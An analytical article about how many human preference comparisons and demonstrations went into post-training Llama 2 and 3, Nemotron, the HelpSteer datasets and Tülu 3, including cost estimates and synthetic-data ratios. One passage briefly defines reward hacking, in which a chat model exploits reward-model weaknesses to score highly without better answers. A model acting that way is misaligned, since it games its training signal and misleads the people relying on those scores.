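Later comparisons were also valuable for reasons other than clarity. They covered harder requests, because Meta asked workers to begin with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. They also contained answers from the latest models, which the reward model needed to learn to score.

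Meta's experiment added data week by week, so the larger training sets also contained newer answers and harder prompts. This makes it difficult to say how much of the improvement came from volume. To separate these effects, the team could have compared training on, for example, 100,000 comparisons from the early weeks with training on 100,000 from the last week, but it reports no such test. The results support the claim that continuing to collect was worthwhile, but they don't show that 1.4 million comparisons like those in the first batch would have worked as well.

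Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations because it thought it had enough. But it gives no such reason for stopping at 1,418,091 comparisons, and its results suggested that more comparisons would have helped.

### The total of 2.9 million

Touvron and colleagues also print a larger total, 2,919,326 comparisons, in a table of "human preference data". It combines Meta's own comparisons with public datasets:

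| Dataset | Comparisons | Share of total | Where the preferences came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 49% | Workers commissioned by Meta |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 36% | Votes by users of question-and-answer sites |
| OpenAI summarisation | 176,625 | 6% | Workers commissioned by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 166,353 | 6% | Workers commissioned by Anthropic |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 3% | Votes by Reddit users |
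| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1% | A synthetic dataset, named after a language model |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | less than 1% | Workers commissioned by OpenAI |

The rows add up to 2,920,903, which is 1,577 more than the printed total. Touvron and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is too small to affect any conclusion, but at least one number in the table must be wrong or out of date.

Meta commissioned slightly less than half of the 2.9 million comparisons. Another 1,113,362 come from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, where users vote on individual posts for their own reasons. The datasets' creators paired higher-scoring posts with lower-scoring ones, so nobody necessarily read the two together and chose between them. In the Stack Exchange data, an older post may also have scored higher only because it had more time to collect votes. Describing all 2.9 million as human annotations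 for Llama 2 would credit Meta with about twice what it contributed and count OpenAI's and Anthropic's work a second time.

Meta used the borrowed public datasets to train its first reward models while it collected its own comparisons. It kept them afterwards because they did no measurable harm and might make reward hacking harder. In reward hacking, the chat model exploits weaknesses in the reward model to earn high scores without giving better answers.

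Meta trained two reward models, each on part of the full collection. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from its safety data and the public datasets. The safety model used all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with about 10 percent helpfulness data mixed in.

Meta did not publish how its 1,418,091 comparisons were split between helpfulness and safety. Touvron and colleagues mention about 900,000 helpfulness samples and 100,000 safety samples in an experiment on the effects of safety training. These figures may not be the missing split, because the samples were used to fine-tune the chat model and the description doesn't identify them as human comparisons.

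### A cost estimate in the wrong unit

Meta has not published what it paid. Scialom has described the annotation budget only as "millions of dollars". When the model came out, Lambert used typical market prices to estimate that the preference data cost about $20 million. On 19 July 2023 he corrected his Interconnects post, saying the estimate was off by a factor of two because he had based it on prompts instead of comparisons. He replaced the figure with "$8 million+", although a summary list near the top of the post still gives about $25 million.

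The mistake is easy to make with conversations of several turns. Suppose a supplier charges $20 for a conversation that starts with one prompt and produces four comparisons, or $5 per comparison. A buyer who multiplies the 1.4 million comparisons in a report by $20 will overestimate the bill by a factor of four.

Lambert's later explanations follow this logic, though the numbers don't quite match. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, he wrote that he had forgotten to divide by the four turns per prompt, and again gave about $8 million. In Latent Space's January 2024 episode, he said he was off by a factor of four and the cost was probably $6 million to $8 million, though Meta might have spent more on other data or on data it threw away. Dividing $20 million by two gives $10 million, and dividing it by four gives $5 million, so he may also have changed his assumptions about prices.

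At $8 million, each of the 1,418,091 comparisons would have cost about $5.60, and each of the estimated 364,000 conversations about $22. At the original $20 million, each comparison would have cost about $14. These are an outsider's estimates at market rates, and Meta may have negotiated a different price for such a large order.

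## What does the Llama 3 report disclose about its human data?

Meta has never published a total for the human annotations behind Llama 3.1, the family of models it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), its report on the models, has a table of comparisons much like the one for Llama 2, but it gives percentages instead of counts. The only large count of human data for any Llama 3 model is in a separate document from April 2024, where Meta mentions more than 10 million "human-annotated examples" without defining "example".

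### Shares without totals

The table describes the comparisons that Meta commissioned for Llama 3.1:

| Category | Share of comparisons | Tokens per answer | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per example | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 271 | 36 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 463 | 114 | 1,621 | 3.2 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 130 | 47 | 708 | 1.6 |
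| Multilingual | 5.19% | 421 | 77 | 1,299 | 1.8 |
| All | 100% | 284 | 45 | 1,042 | 3.8 |

As in the Llama 2 table, an "example" is the conversation up to that point plus one of the answers. General English includes everything outside the other three categories, from factual questions to requests with precise instructions.

These figures are not enough to calculate the number of comparisons. Weighting each category's answer length by its share of comparisons gives the 284 tokens in the bottom row, whether there were 500,000 comparisons or 5 million. The averages do show how the work was distributed. Coding examples make up only 7 percent of the comparisons but almost 11 percent of the text, because they are long.

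Answers were also longer than in Llama 2, averaging 284 tokens, up from 234. These counts understate the change because Llama 3 uses fewer tokens for the same text, up to 15 percent fewer according to the announcement of the first Llama 3 models (Meta, 2024). An answer of 284 tokens could therefore have taken as many as 334 in Llama 2, which would make the average answer 43 percent longer instead of 21 percent. Meta attributes the longer prompts and answers to more complex tasks.

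### What changed for the annotators

Meta trained Llama 3.1 in six rounds and collected new comparisons and fine-tuning data in each. As the models improved, it asked annotators for harder prompts in areas where the models were still weak. Two different models answered each prompt. Some were specialized, such as one that Meta trained mostly on code to give annotators better programming answers to choose from.

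Annotators picked the better answer and graded their preference on four levels, as they had for Llama 2. For Llama 3, Meta added a step in which annotators could improve the chosen answer by rewriting it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise the answer. An "edited" answer may therefore contain no text written by a person.

Each edit produced a ranking of three answers: edited, chosen and rejected. The ranking contains three comparisons, but the annotator made only one choice and one edit, from which Meta could infer that the edited answer ranked above the rejected one. Meta did not publish how many prompts had an edited answer, so a total that counted every pair could be up to three times the number of choices annotators made.

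For tool use, annotators judged individual messages instead of whole replies. Suppose a user asks for a chart of city populations. The model might send one message to call a search engine, another to run Python code and a third to present the chart. At each step, the annotator chose between two messages, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. This one question could therefore lead to three judgements.

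If both messages had serious problems, the annotator edited one of them instead. Meta then had a corrected message but no judgment of which original was better. To reduce the number of corrections, Meta had first taught the model basic tool use with synthetic data (examples written by models). The published share of 5.89 percent combines tool use with reasoning, so readers can't tell from it how many comparisons were between single messages.

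Meta also discarded many more comparisons between similar answers. For Llama 2, it had trained on all four grades of preference and used the grade to set the margin in the reward model's formula. For Llama 3.1, it dropped the margin, whose benefit had shrunk as the amount of data grew, and trained only on comparisons graded "better" or "significantly better". This rule was stricter than Anthropic's, which had excluded only the weakest level of preference from its dataset.

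This rule could greatly reduce any total. If annotators had placed half of their choices in the two weaker grades, two million comparisons would have left one million for training. Meta says the percentages in its table cover data "used for Llama 3 alignment", which suggests that it calculated them after discarding the comparisons with weaker grades, but it doesn't confirm this.

Meta trained each new reward model on all the remaining comparisons it had collected so far. For direct preference optimization (DPO), it mainly used the latest batches, because older ones contained answers from weaker models. A comparison from the first round could therefore help train the last reward model without being used directly in the final round of DPO.

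### Where people remain in the fine-tuning data

Models wrote most of the answers that Llama 3.1 learned to imitate. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), attributes the "vast majority" of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples to synthetic data generation. People still supplied many of the prompts. For each prompt an annotator had written while comparing answers, the latest model, or one specialised in the topic, typically generated between 10 and 30 answers. Meta then kept the answer its reward model scored highest, a method called rejection sampling.

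For 100,000 prompts, this means one to three million answers, of which 100,000 go on to further filtering. No person has to read any of them. People supplied the prompts, and their comparisons trained the reward model used to select answers. Since the prompts and comparisons came from the same conversations, adding the two datasets together would count some of the human work twice.

Meta gives shares for the fine-tuning data as well, again without a total:

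| Category | Share of comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 52.66% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 21.19% |
| Code | 6.93% | 14.89% |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.14% |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 3.01% |
| Long context | not listed | 0.11% |

Code, reasoning and tool use make up 13 percent of the comparisons but 36 percent of the fine-tuning examples. This is probably because software can check many of these answers, which makes it easier to produce reliable examples without people.

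Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for fine-tuning. For about one million of them, the model wrote a solution and tests, ran the tests, and tried again if the solution failed. Another 1.2 million or so covered tasks such as explaining, documenting and debugging code. The remaining 500,000 or so presumably came from the third method Meta describes, translating programs from common programming languages into less common ones. Meta says intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the weaknesses this data targeted, but that synthetic data was cheaper and didn't depend on annotators' expertise.

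These figures allow a rough guess at the missing total. If the fine-tuning set included all 2.7 million examples and they made up its whole code category, it would have contained about 18 million examples. But Meta filtered its data, repeated some sources and used only part of others, so the true total could be quite different.

Meta considered it largely impractical to have people read and annotate long documents, so it relied mostly on synthetic questions and summaries. The average long-context example has 38,136 tokens, or nearly 29,000 words. In mathematics, Meta asked people to write questions about skills the model lacked, and the model generated the step-by-step solutions.

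Multilingual data is the only category for which Meta publishes a human share:

| Source of multilingual SFT data | Share | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 2.4% | Linguists and native speakers produced them for Meta |
| Rejection-sampled data | 18.8% | Annotators wrote the prompts and a model wrote the answers |
| Data from other language tasks | 44.2% | Existing material such as exam questions and translated texts, rewritten as dialogues |
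| Translated reasoning data | 34.6% | None described; Meta machine-translated synthetic mathematics problems |

The 2.4 percent is therefore the share of new human annotations, and people also wrote text in other parts of the data. People's role within that share isn't entirely clear either, because Meta describes the annotations as mostly open-ended prompts and doesn't specify who answered them.

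If this breakdown applies to the 3.01 percent in the previous table, multilingual human annotations make up about 0.07 percent of all fine-tuning examples. Neither percentage is the human share of Llama 3.1's data as a whole. Meta gives no equivalent figure for English, where it had far more prompts from annotators.

### Ten million of what?

In the model card (a short document describing a model) for the first Llama 3 models, dated 18 April 2024, Meta says that the fine-tuning data includes public instruction datasets "as well as over 10M human-annotated examples". In the card for Llama 3.1, *Llama 3.1 8B*, dated 23 July 2024, the corresponding sentence ends with "over 25M synthetically generated examples". That card gives no number for human data and mentions it only in connection with safety, where Meta combined human data from its suppliers with synthetic data.

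Neither card defines an example, and Meta's own reports use the word in more than one way. The following readings of the April figure are all possible:

| If one "example" is | 10 million examples would be |
|---|---|
| A comparison | 10 million choices between two answers |
| A turn in a dialogue | 10 million comparisons if annotators made one at every turn, fewer if they didn't |
| One answer with the conversation before it | At most 5 million comparisons, since each has two answers, or three after an edit |
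| One person's rating or judgement | About 3.3 million comparisons if three people judged each pair |
| Any item with a human label, including borrowed data | An unknown number of new annotations, plus data that others had collected |

Meta's model card for the smallest Llama 2 model, *Llama 2 7b*, gives the first reading some support. It lists "over one million new human-annotated examples", which fits the 1,418,091 comparisons in the Llama 2 report. If Meta had counted each answer separately, it could have reported more than 2.8 million. It probably counted comparisons for Llama 2, perhaps with the much smaller number of demonstrations added, and may have done the same for Llama 3.

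The Llama 3 card does not describe its 10 million annotations as new, so they could include comparisons Meta had already collected for Llama 2 or borrowed from others. The Llama 2 collection contained about 1.5 million borrowed comparisons. The Llama 3 card lists public instruction datasets separately, but those usually contain prompts with answers rather than comparisons, so the 10 million could still include public comparisons.

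The April figure of 10 million could also include human prompts with answers from a model. Meta used rejection sampling for the April models too, and the resulting examples might count as human-annotated if classified by the origin of the prompt, but would count as synthetic if classified by the origin of the answer. The same kind of example could therefore be part of the 10 million in April and the 25 million synthetic examples in July.

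For this reason, the two numbers shouldn't be added to calculate that 71 percent of Llama 3's data was synthetic. They also apply to different models. The April release had two models intended for English, whereas Llama 3.1 covered eight languages, tool use and much longer texts. Meta trained the April models with both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but chose DPO for Llama 3.1 after finding that it needed less computing power and gave better results.

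Applying the July report's percentages to the April total would create a similar problem. The result would be 8.2 million general English comparisons and 693,000 coding comparisons, but Meta published neither figure, and the calculation assumes that the April examples were all comparisons and had the same mix of topics as the July data. It is safest to cite the April total with its date and in Meta's wording. Any claim about growth since Llama 2 depends on what Meta counted.

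Meta gave no human count in July, but the report it published on the same day describes new human comparisons in every round. This suggests that Meta was still commissioning annotations.

### What Meta has disclosed since

For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta published only the proportions of data it had removed. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a short stage of DPO. Meta had found that too much fine-tuning and DPO could limit the model's exploration during reinforcement learning. It used Llama models to identify easy examples and removed more than half of the data. For Behemoth, a much larger model still in training, it removed 95 percent of the fine-tuning data.

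If Meta started from the same collection for Behemoth and the smaller models, it kept about a tenth as many examples for Behemoth. However, Meta did not disclose the collection's size or how much of it people wrote, so the percentages can't be converted into a number of annotations.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on how much they disclose, and its *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta no credit for disclosures about human data. Llama 4 scores zero on the sources of new human-generated data, the instructions given to the people who made it, and their pay and working conditions. It also scores zero on the sources and purpose of synthetic data. Meta did receive the point for disclosing the size of its data, but the figure it disclosed was the 22 trillion tokens it used to train a Llama 4 model before post-training.

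In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without releasing its weights. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to "curate training data" on health. This is a count of people, and their work could have involved writing answers, correcting them or selecting existing material. The total would be about 10,000 items if each physician handled 10, or a million if each handled 1,000.

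Meta has not disclosed the training data or methods for its Muse Spark model, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The chapters of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* cover risks, robustness, behaviour and content safety, and none is devoted to training data.

Other signs suggest that Meta still invests heavily in human data. According to Fortune (2026), Meta spent $14.3 billion in 2025 on a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, which had supplied annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, June 2026) reported that Meta had drafted engineers from a unit of 6,500 people to label data. The 6,500 figure covers the whole unit, so it isn't a count of annotators.

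## How did Nemotron manage with about 20,000 human annotations?

NVIDIA trained its chat model Nemotron-4 340B Instruct on about 20,000 human-annotated items and used other models to generate the rest of the data. It released the model in June 2024, a month before Llama 3.1. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), about 10,000 of the items went into supervised fine-tuning. The rest were the answer pairs in HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA used for its reward model and for preference fine-tuning. Synthetic data made up more than 98 percent of the examples in the two fine-tuning stages.

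NVIDIA could manage with so few annotations because its reward model, once trained on the human ratings, could score any number of new answers. The figure is also low because it doesn't count each rating separately. Annotators made roughly 128,000 ratings for the 10,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, and NVIDIA kept about 64,000.

### How a reward model multiplies human ratings

The procedure had six steps:

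1. **People rated answers.** The ratings in HelpSteer2 cover five scales, such as helpfulness and verbosity.
2. **NVIDIA trained the reward model.** It took the base version of Nemotron-4 340B and replaced the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a number for each scale. A weighted sum of the five numbers gives an overall score.
3. **A model wrote prompts.** Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, generated tasks from 3,000 topics, 12,000 Python keywords and 17,000 mathematics keywords. NVIDIA added prompts from real chatbot users, which turned out to be harder than the synthetic ones.
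4. **A model wrote conversations for supervised fine-tuning.** It played both the user and the assistant for three turns. NVIDIA removed conversations that the reward model scored below a threshold.
5. **Several models answered each prompt to create preference data.** The reward model scored the answers, and these scores determined which answer NVIDIA labelled as preferred and which as rejected.
6. **NVIDIA trained a new model on the results and repeated the process.** Mixtral generated the first round of data and an early version of Nemotron generated the second.

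NVIDIA produced some preference labels without human annotators. If a mathematics problem had a known solution, or a program could check whether an answer followed instructions, NVIDIA used the solution or the program to identify the better answer. In early rounds it also asked a language model to compare two answers, once in each order, and kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed. It later switched to the reward model, which was right 87 percent of the time on a test with closely matched answers, compared with 54 percent for the language model.

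This method multiplies the annotators' errors as well as their good judgements. If they had tended to overrate confident answers, for example, the reward model could have learned the same bias and applied it to every synthetic pair.

### How many synthetic pairs for each human annotation?

The sizes of the training sets make it possible to check NVIDIA's figure of 98 percent:

| Training stage | Examples |
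|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on code | about 800,000 |
| General supervised fine-tuning | 200,000 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 160,000 |
| Reward-aware preference optimization, a variant of DPO that also uses the size of the gap between two scores | 300,000 |

These add up to 1.46 million examples. The 20,000 human items are 1.4 percent of that, which is consistent with the published figure. That figure depends heavily on the coding examples, without which the human items would make up 3 percent of the data.

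The ratio of machine-labelled pairs to human annotations depends even more on what you count. The lower figures below use only the largest preference set, while the higher ones add the DPO set, which may overlap with it.

| Human unit | Number | Machine-labelled pairs per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated items of both kinds | about 20,000 | 15 to 23 |
| Pairs in HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 28 to 43 |
| Ratings kept | about 64,000 | 5 to 7 |
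| Ratings made | about 128,000 | 2 to 4 |

The true ratios may be slightly lower, because NVIDIA also used HelpSteer2 for preference fine-tuning and may have included its pairs in these sets. The second row is the natural one to use because it compares pairs with pairs, but it overstates how much human effort the reward model saved.

NVIDIA doesn't specify whether people wrote the prompts, the answers or both for the 10,000 supervised fine-tuning items. It also trained on older datasets with human annotations, including questions about financial reports and Wikipedia tables, but doesn't say whether the 20,000 includes them. The safest reading is that 20,000 is NVIDIA's approximate count, in mixed units, of the human-annotated items it relied on.

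### The HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA has published three generations of human annotations under the name HelpSteer. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) described the first. The two main parts of the third were released in the same month and cover almost the same pairs of answers. One part is the comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, and the other is the written feedback and edits released with *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

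| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) | HelpSteer3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 37,120 rated answers | 21,362 rated answers, in 10,681 pairs | 40,476 compared pairs; 81,642 answers with feedback; 14,461 edited answers |
| Annotators per item | 1 | 3 to 5, three kept | 3 to 5, three kept, for comparisons and feedback |
| What they recorded | Scores on five scales | Scores on five scales, and a preference | A preference with a reason; written feedback; edits |
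| Share discarded | About 20% of prompts, plus some ratings | About 50% of annotations | Not published |
| Annotators | About 200, in the US | About 1,000, in the US | More than 7,000, in over 80 countries |
| Languages | English | English | English and 13 others, plus 14 programming languages |

NVIDIA's headline count fell from 37,000 in the first generation to 10,000 in the second, while the number of ratings behind it rose from about 37,000 to 64,000. This is because the first count is of single answers with one rating each, while the second is of pairs of answers with three ratings per answer.

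The number of annotators grew faster than the amount of data. The first dataset has about 186 ratings per annotator and the second about 64. In HelpSteer3-Preference, more than 6,400 people produced the roughly 121,000 judgements that NVIDIA kept, or about 19 each. NVIDIA needed more people partly because it wanted specialists. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts.

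HelpSteer2 also has comparisons not included in its headline count. While rating each pair of answers, the annotators chose the one they preferred and explained why. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released these choices four months after the ratings because they had lacked the resources to test them earlier. They dropped 10 percent of the tasks because annotators disagreed too much, and 22 percent of the remaining pairs because the average preference rounded to zero. This left 7,118 comparisons.

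The same people rated and compared the answers, so the team could test how well ratings convert into comparisons. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, and converting the ratings to comparisons would have lost those preferences. Even so, the best reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0 percent accuracy, about the same as the 92.7 percent for the best one trained only on comparisons.

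HelpSteer3 required much more work per item. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues published with the comparisons asked each annotator to score both answers on five scales, write 50 to 250 words about each answer, choose the better one and give a short reason. The full task was 14 entries per annotator (ten scores, three pieces of writing and one choice). If all three retained annotators completed it, each of the 40,476 pairs has 42 entries, or about 1.7 million in total.

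HelpSteer3's written feedback comes to roughly 18 million words, with three comments averaging 438 characters on each of the 81,642 answers. All the answers in InstructGPT's demonstrations come to about 470,000 words. The two kinds of text serve different purposes, because HelpSteer3's annotators were criticising answers instead of writing them from scratch, but the volume of human writing is far larger than one would expect from a count of 40,476.

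A separate group of people then edited answers using this feedback. Some early editors ignored it and changed what they personally disliked, so NVIDIA had those answers edited again. Wang and colleagues paired the good edits with the bad ones as examples from which a model could learn the difference.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports that HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons, with 38,459 for training and the rest for validation. Removing ties leaves 36,299, which cover only 22,756 different prompts.

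### Nemotron after 2024

NVIDIA's later reports describe more synthetic data and more automatic checking. For *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), the company fine-tuned smaller models on answers from a stronger reasoning model, then used reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable solutions. It still used human preferences, but how many is harder to establish.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, which writes an assessment of the answers before scoring them. The training data included HelpSteer3, some of the votes in a dataset from Arena, and synthetic safety data. The main description of this data gives no total, but the Arena dataset's name suggests that it contains about 140,000 votes. The human-annotated part therefore probably contained at most about 180,000 comparisons, of which NVIDIA had commissioned no more than 40,476.

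NVIDIA reused the same collection for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), so adding up the human data behind each Nemotron model would count many annotations more than once. In the training description for the first *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), it mentions human comparisons without giving a number.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) still had a separate stage for preference training, after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and software engineering. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released the reward model it had used. Outsiders can therefore reuse what the model learned from human annotations, but they can't tell from it how many there were.

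For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October, NVIDIA lists "newly collected preference data" among its additions. The description doesn't specify how much data was collected or whether people or models made the judgements. NVIDIA appears to be still adding to its preference data, but this is not evidence that it is commissioning more human work than before.

In this kind of training, the ratio of machine judgements to human ones is no longer fixed, because the language model keeps producing new answers and the reward model keeps judging them. Computing power, rather than the number of human annotations, limits how many judgements the reward model can make. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, the reward model compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, so 16 answers would require 120 comparisons. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA instead compared each answer with a fixed one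 from Google's Gemma 4, so 16 answers would require only 16 comparisons.

### Can a small count be enough?

NVIDIA's best evidence that it can comes from training the same model, Llama 3 70B, on different human datasets. Wang and colleagues measured how often each resulting reward model gave the better of two answers a higher score on RewardBench, a standard test:

| Training data | Size | Accuracy |
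|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 answers, three ratings each | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant, annotated by volunteers | 59,400 conversations | 79.1% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | about 162,000 comparisons | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 answers, one rating each | 66.1% |

HelpSteer2 is the smallest of the four by number of items and gave the best result. It also has newer and better answers, more ratings per answer and stricter filtering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It shows that a small, carefully made dataset can be more useful than a larger, older one, but not that 10,000 pairs are as good as 100,000 of the same quality. NVIDIA's researchers later stopped using RewardBench, partly because its right and wrong mathematics answers were formatted differently, so reward models could tell them apart by formatting alone.

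In experiments with HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used a harder test, RM-Bench, and again found no simple benefit from more data. A reward model trained on the 8,063 multilingual pairs scored 82.4 percent, while one trained on all 40,476 scored 78.5 percent. But whether a small dataset is enough can depend on the test. The multilingual pairs did worse when Wang and colleagues used reward models to train a chat model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the multilingual reward model raised the chat model's score from 62.4 to 69.8, while a reward model trained on the other 32,413 pairs raised it to 87.0.

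The best-known case for using few examples came earlier, in *LIMA* (2023). Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They selected 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the other 250 were written by hand. Human judges found the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge before post-training, so a few good examples can teach it how to present that knowledge.

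LIMA mattered because many developers were then collecting tens of thousands of demonstrations. But the judges preferred GPT-4 in the other 57 percent of cases, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their model was less robust than commercial products. The count of 1,000 also leaves out the work of searching much more material for suitable examples.

*ALMA* (2024) combined fewer than 10,000 human-labelled examples with synthetic data to train a Llama 3 base model over eleven rounds. Its researchers put this at less than 1 percent of the usual amount of human data. The resulting model scored close to Meta's own chat version on five tests, but GPT-4o and a reward model were the judges, so the scores may not reflect what people would prefer.

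Nemotron-4 performed about as well as a version of GPT-4 in NVIDIA's human evaluation, winning 28 percent of the comparisons on 136 prompts, tying 47 percent and losing 25 percent. But after Meta released Llama 3.1, for which it had commissioned human comparisons in six rounds, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Nemotron was "largely not seen as a comparably strong fine-tune". He was reporting a general impression rather than a measurement, and the two companies started from different base models, so their results don't show how much Nemotron lost by using less human data.

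### What the same money buys

A fairer test would give human and synthetic data the same budget. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human or Synthetic?*, using three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two tasks: giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts.

The human data came from existing comparisons, including HelpSteer3 and OpenAI's summarisation dataset. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 generated conversations and pairs of answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then judged each pair 32 times, and the answer it chose most often was labelled the better one.

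The researchers estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on what Anthropic had paid for an earlier dataset. A synthetic comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation, almost all of it for judging. Generating the helpfulness data cost less than $16, while judging about 106,000 pairs repeatedly cost $1,053.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic helpfulness comparisons |
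|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

For each budget, the team fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, then trained them on the comparisons with DPO. A separate language model judged how often the trained models' answers beat a reference answer on 2,048 test prompts.

Most of the benefit from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. After that, the models stopped improving or got worse. Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88 to 79 percent when the budget rose to $1,000, and more of its answers broke off mid-sentence.

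Training on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3 data had little effect on helpfulness. At $13,000, two of the three models beat their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B won 59 percent of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human data and 72 percent with the best synthetic dataset. Small amounts of human data made Qwen-2.5-7B worse at summarising. Its win rate fell from 41 percent before training to 20 percent after 230 examples, and it needed about 6,000 to recover.

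Banerjee and colleagues write in their abstract that human data needs a budget "roughly two orders of magnitude larger" to close the gap on helpfulness. Their numbers suggest a smaller difference. The $13,000 budget for human data is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data did well, and 13 times the largest synthetic budget. They didn't test human helpfulness data between $1,000 and $13,000, so it might have caught up at $6,000, for example.

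However, $1.30 is probably too low for HelpSteer3, because at least three people judged each pair and explained their choices. At the roughly $5.60 per comparison implied by Lambert's estimate for Llama 2, 10,000 comparisons would cost $56,000. The team found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range is narrow.

Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally produced worse models than spending it all on the better one, even when 99 percent of the money went to human data. The type of human data also mattered. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit users' votes left all three models worse than before.

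These results may not apply directly to a large developer. The models were small, and a better generator might have raised the best performance achievable with synthetic data. The reference answers for helpfulness came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, so a high win rate means beating a fairly old model. The judge is a weak point, particularly for summarisation. When two of the researchers compared 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time, so it is hard to know whether a higher win rate reflects better summaries.

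The synthetic budget also covers only the cost of running the generator and the judge, not what their developers spent on training them, including any human annotation. Tülu 3, for instance, was trained partly on answers written by people. Nemotron's count of 20,000 likewise excludes any human data that Mistral used to train the model that generated NVIDIA's first synthetic conversations.

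## How much human-written data is in Tülu and other fully open recipes?

People wrote or corrected both the prompt and the answer in about 12 percent of the 939,344 examples that the Allen Institute for AI used to fine-tune Tülu 3. Most of that 12 percent comes from Aya, a multilingual dataset. Without Aya, the share is 1.8 percent. The institute wrote very little of this text itself and took the rest from datasets that others had published.

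The answer can be this precise because the recipe is fully open, meaning that the developer publishes the training data and code along with the model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists every dataset used and the number of examples taken from each, so readers can add up the counts, look up where each dataset came from and decide for themselves what counts as human. They cannot do this with the percentages Meta published for Llama 3.1. In November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on the leaderboard now called Arena had released its post-training data. However, Tülu 3 is open only from post-training onwards, because it starts from the base version of Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not released.

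### Who wrote Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples?

| Who wrote the prompt | Who wrote the answer | Datasets | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | No Robots (9,500), OpenAssistant (7,132), the Tülu team's own (240) | 16,872 | 1.8% |
| People, sometimes by editing | People, sometimes by editing | Aya | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Researchers, by adding instructions to older datasets | Mostly the older datasets' annotators | FLAN | 89,982 | 9.6% |
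| Chatbot users | GPT-4 | WildChat | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| People and models | Mostly models | Three safety datasets | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| People and models | Mostly models | Three existing mathematics and coding datasets | 221,588 | 23.6% |
| Models | Models | Five new datasets on mathematics, coding and precise instructions | 284,919 | 30.3% |
| Not specified | Not specified | SciRIFF and TableGPT, on scientific papers and tables | 15,000 | 1.6% |

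FLAN needs its own row because its human annotations come from older datasets and weren't made to show an assistant how to reply. Researchers turned these datasets, built for tasks such as question answering and classification, into requests by adding instructions. For example, if an annotator had labelled a film review "positive", that label could become the answer to a request to classify the review.

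People supplied only the prompts in WildChat, by using a chatbot for their own purposes. If those prompts count as human-written, the human-written share of Tülu 3's prompts is at least 23 percent, even without FLAN. The human-written share of answers stays at 12 percent.

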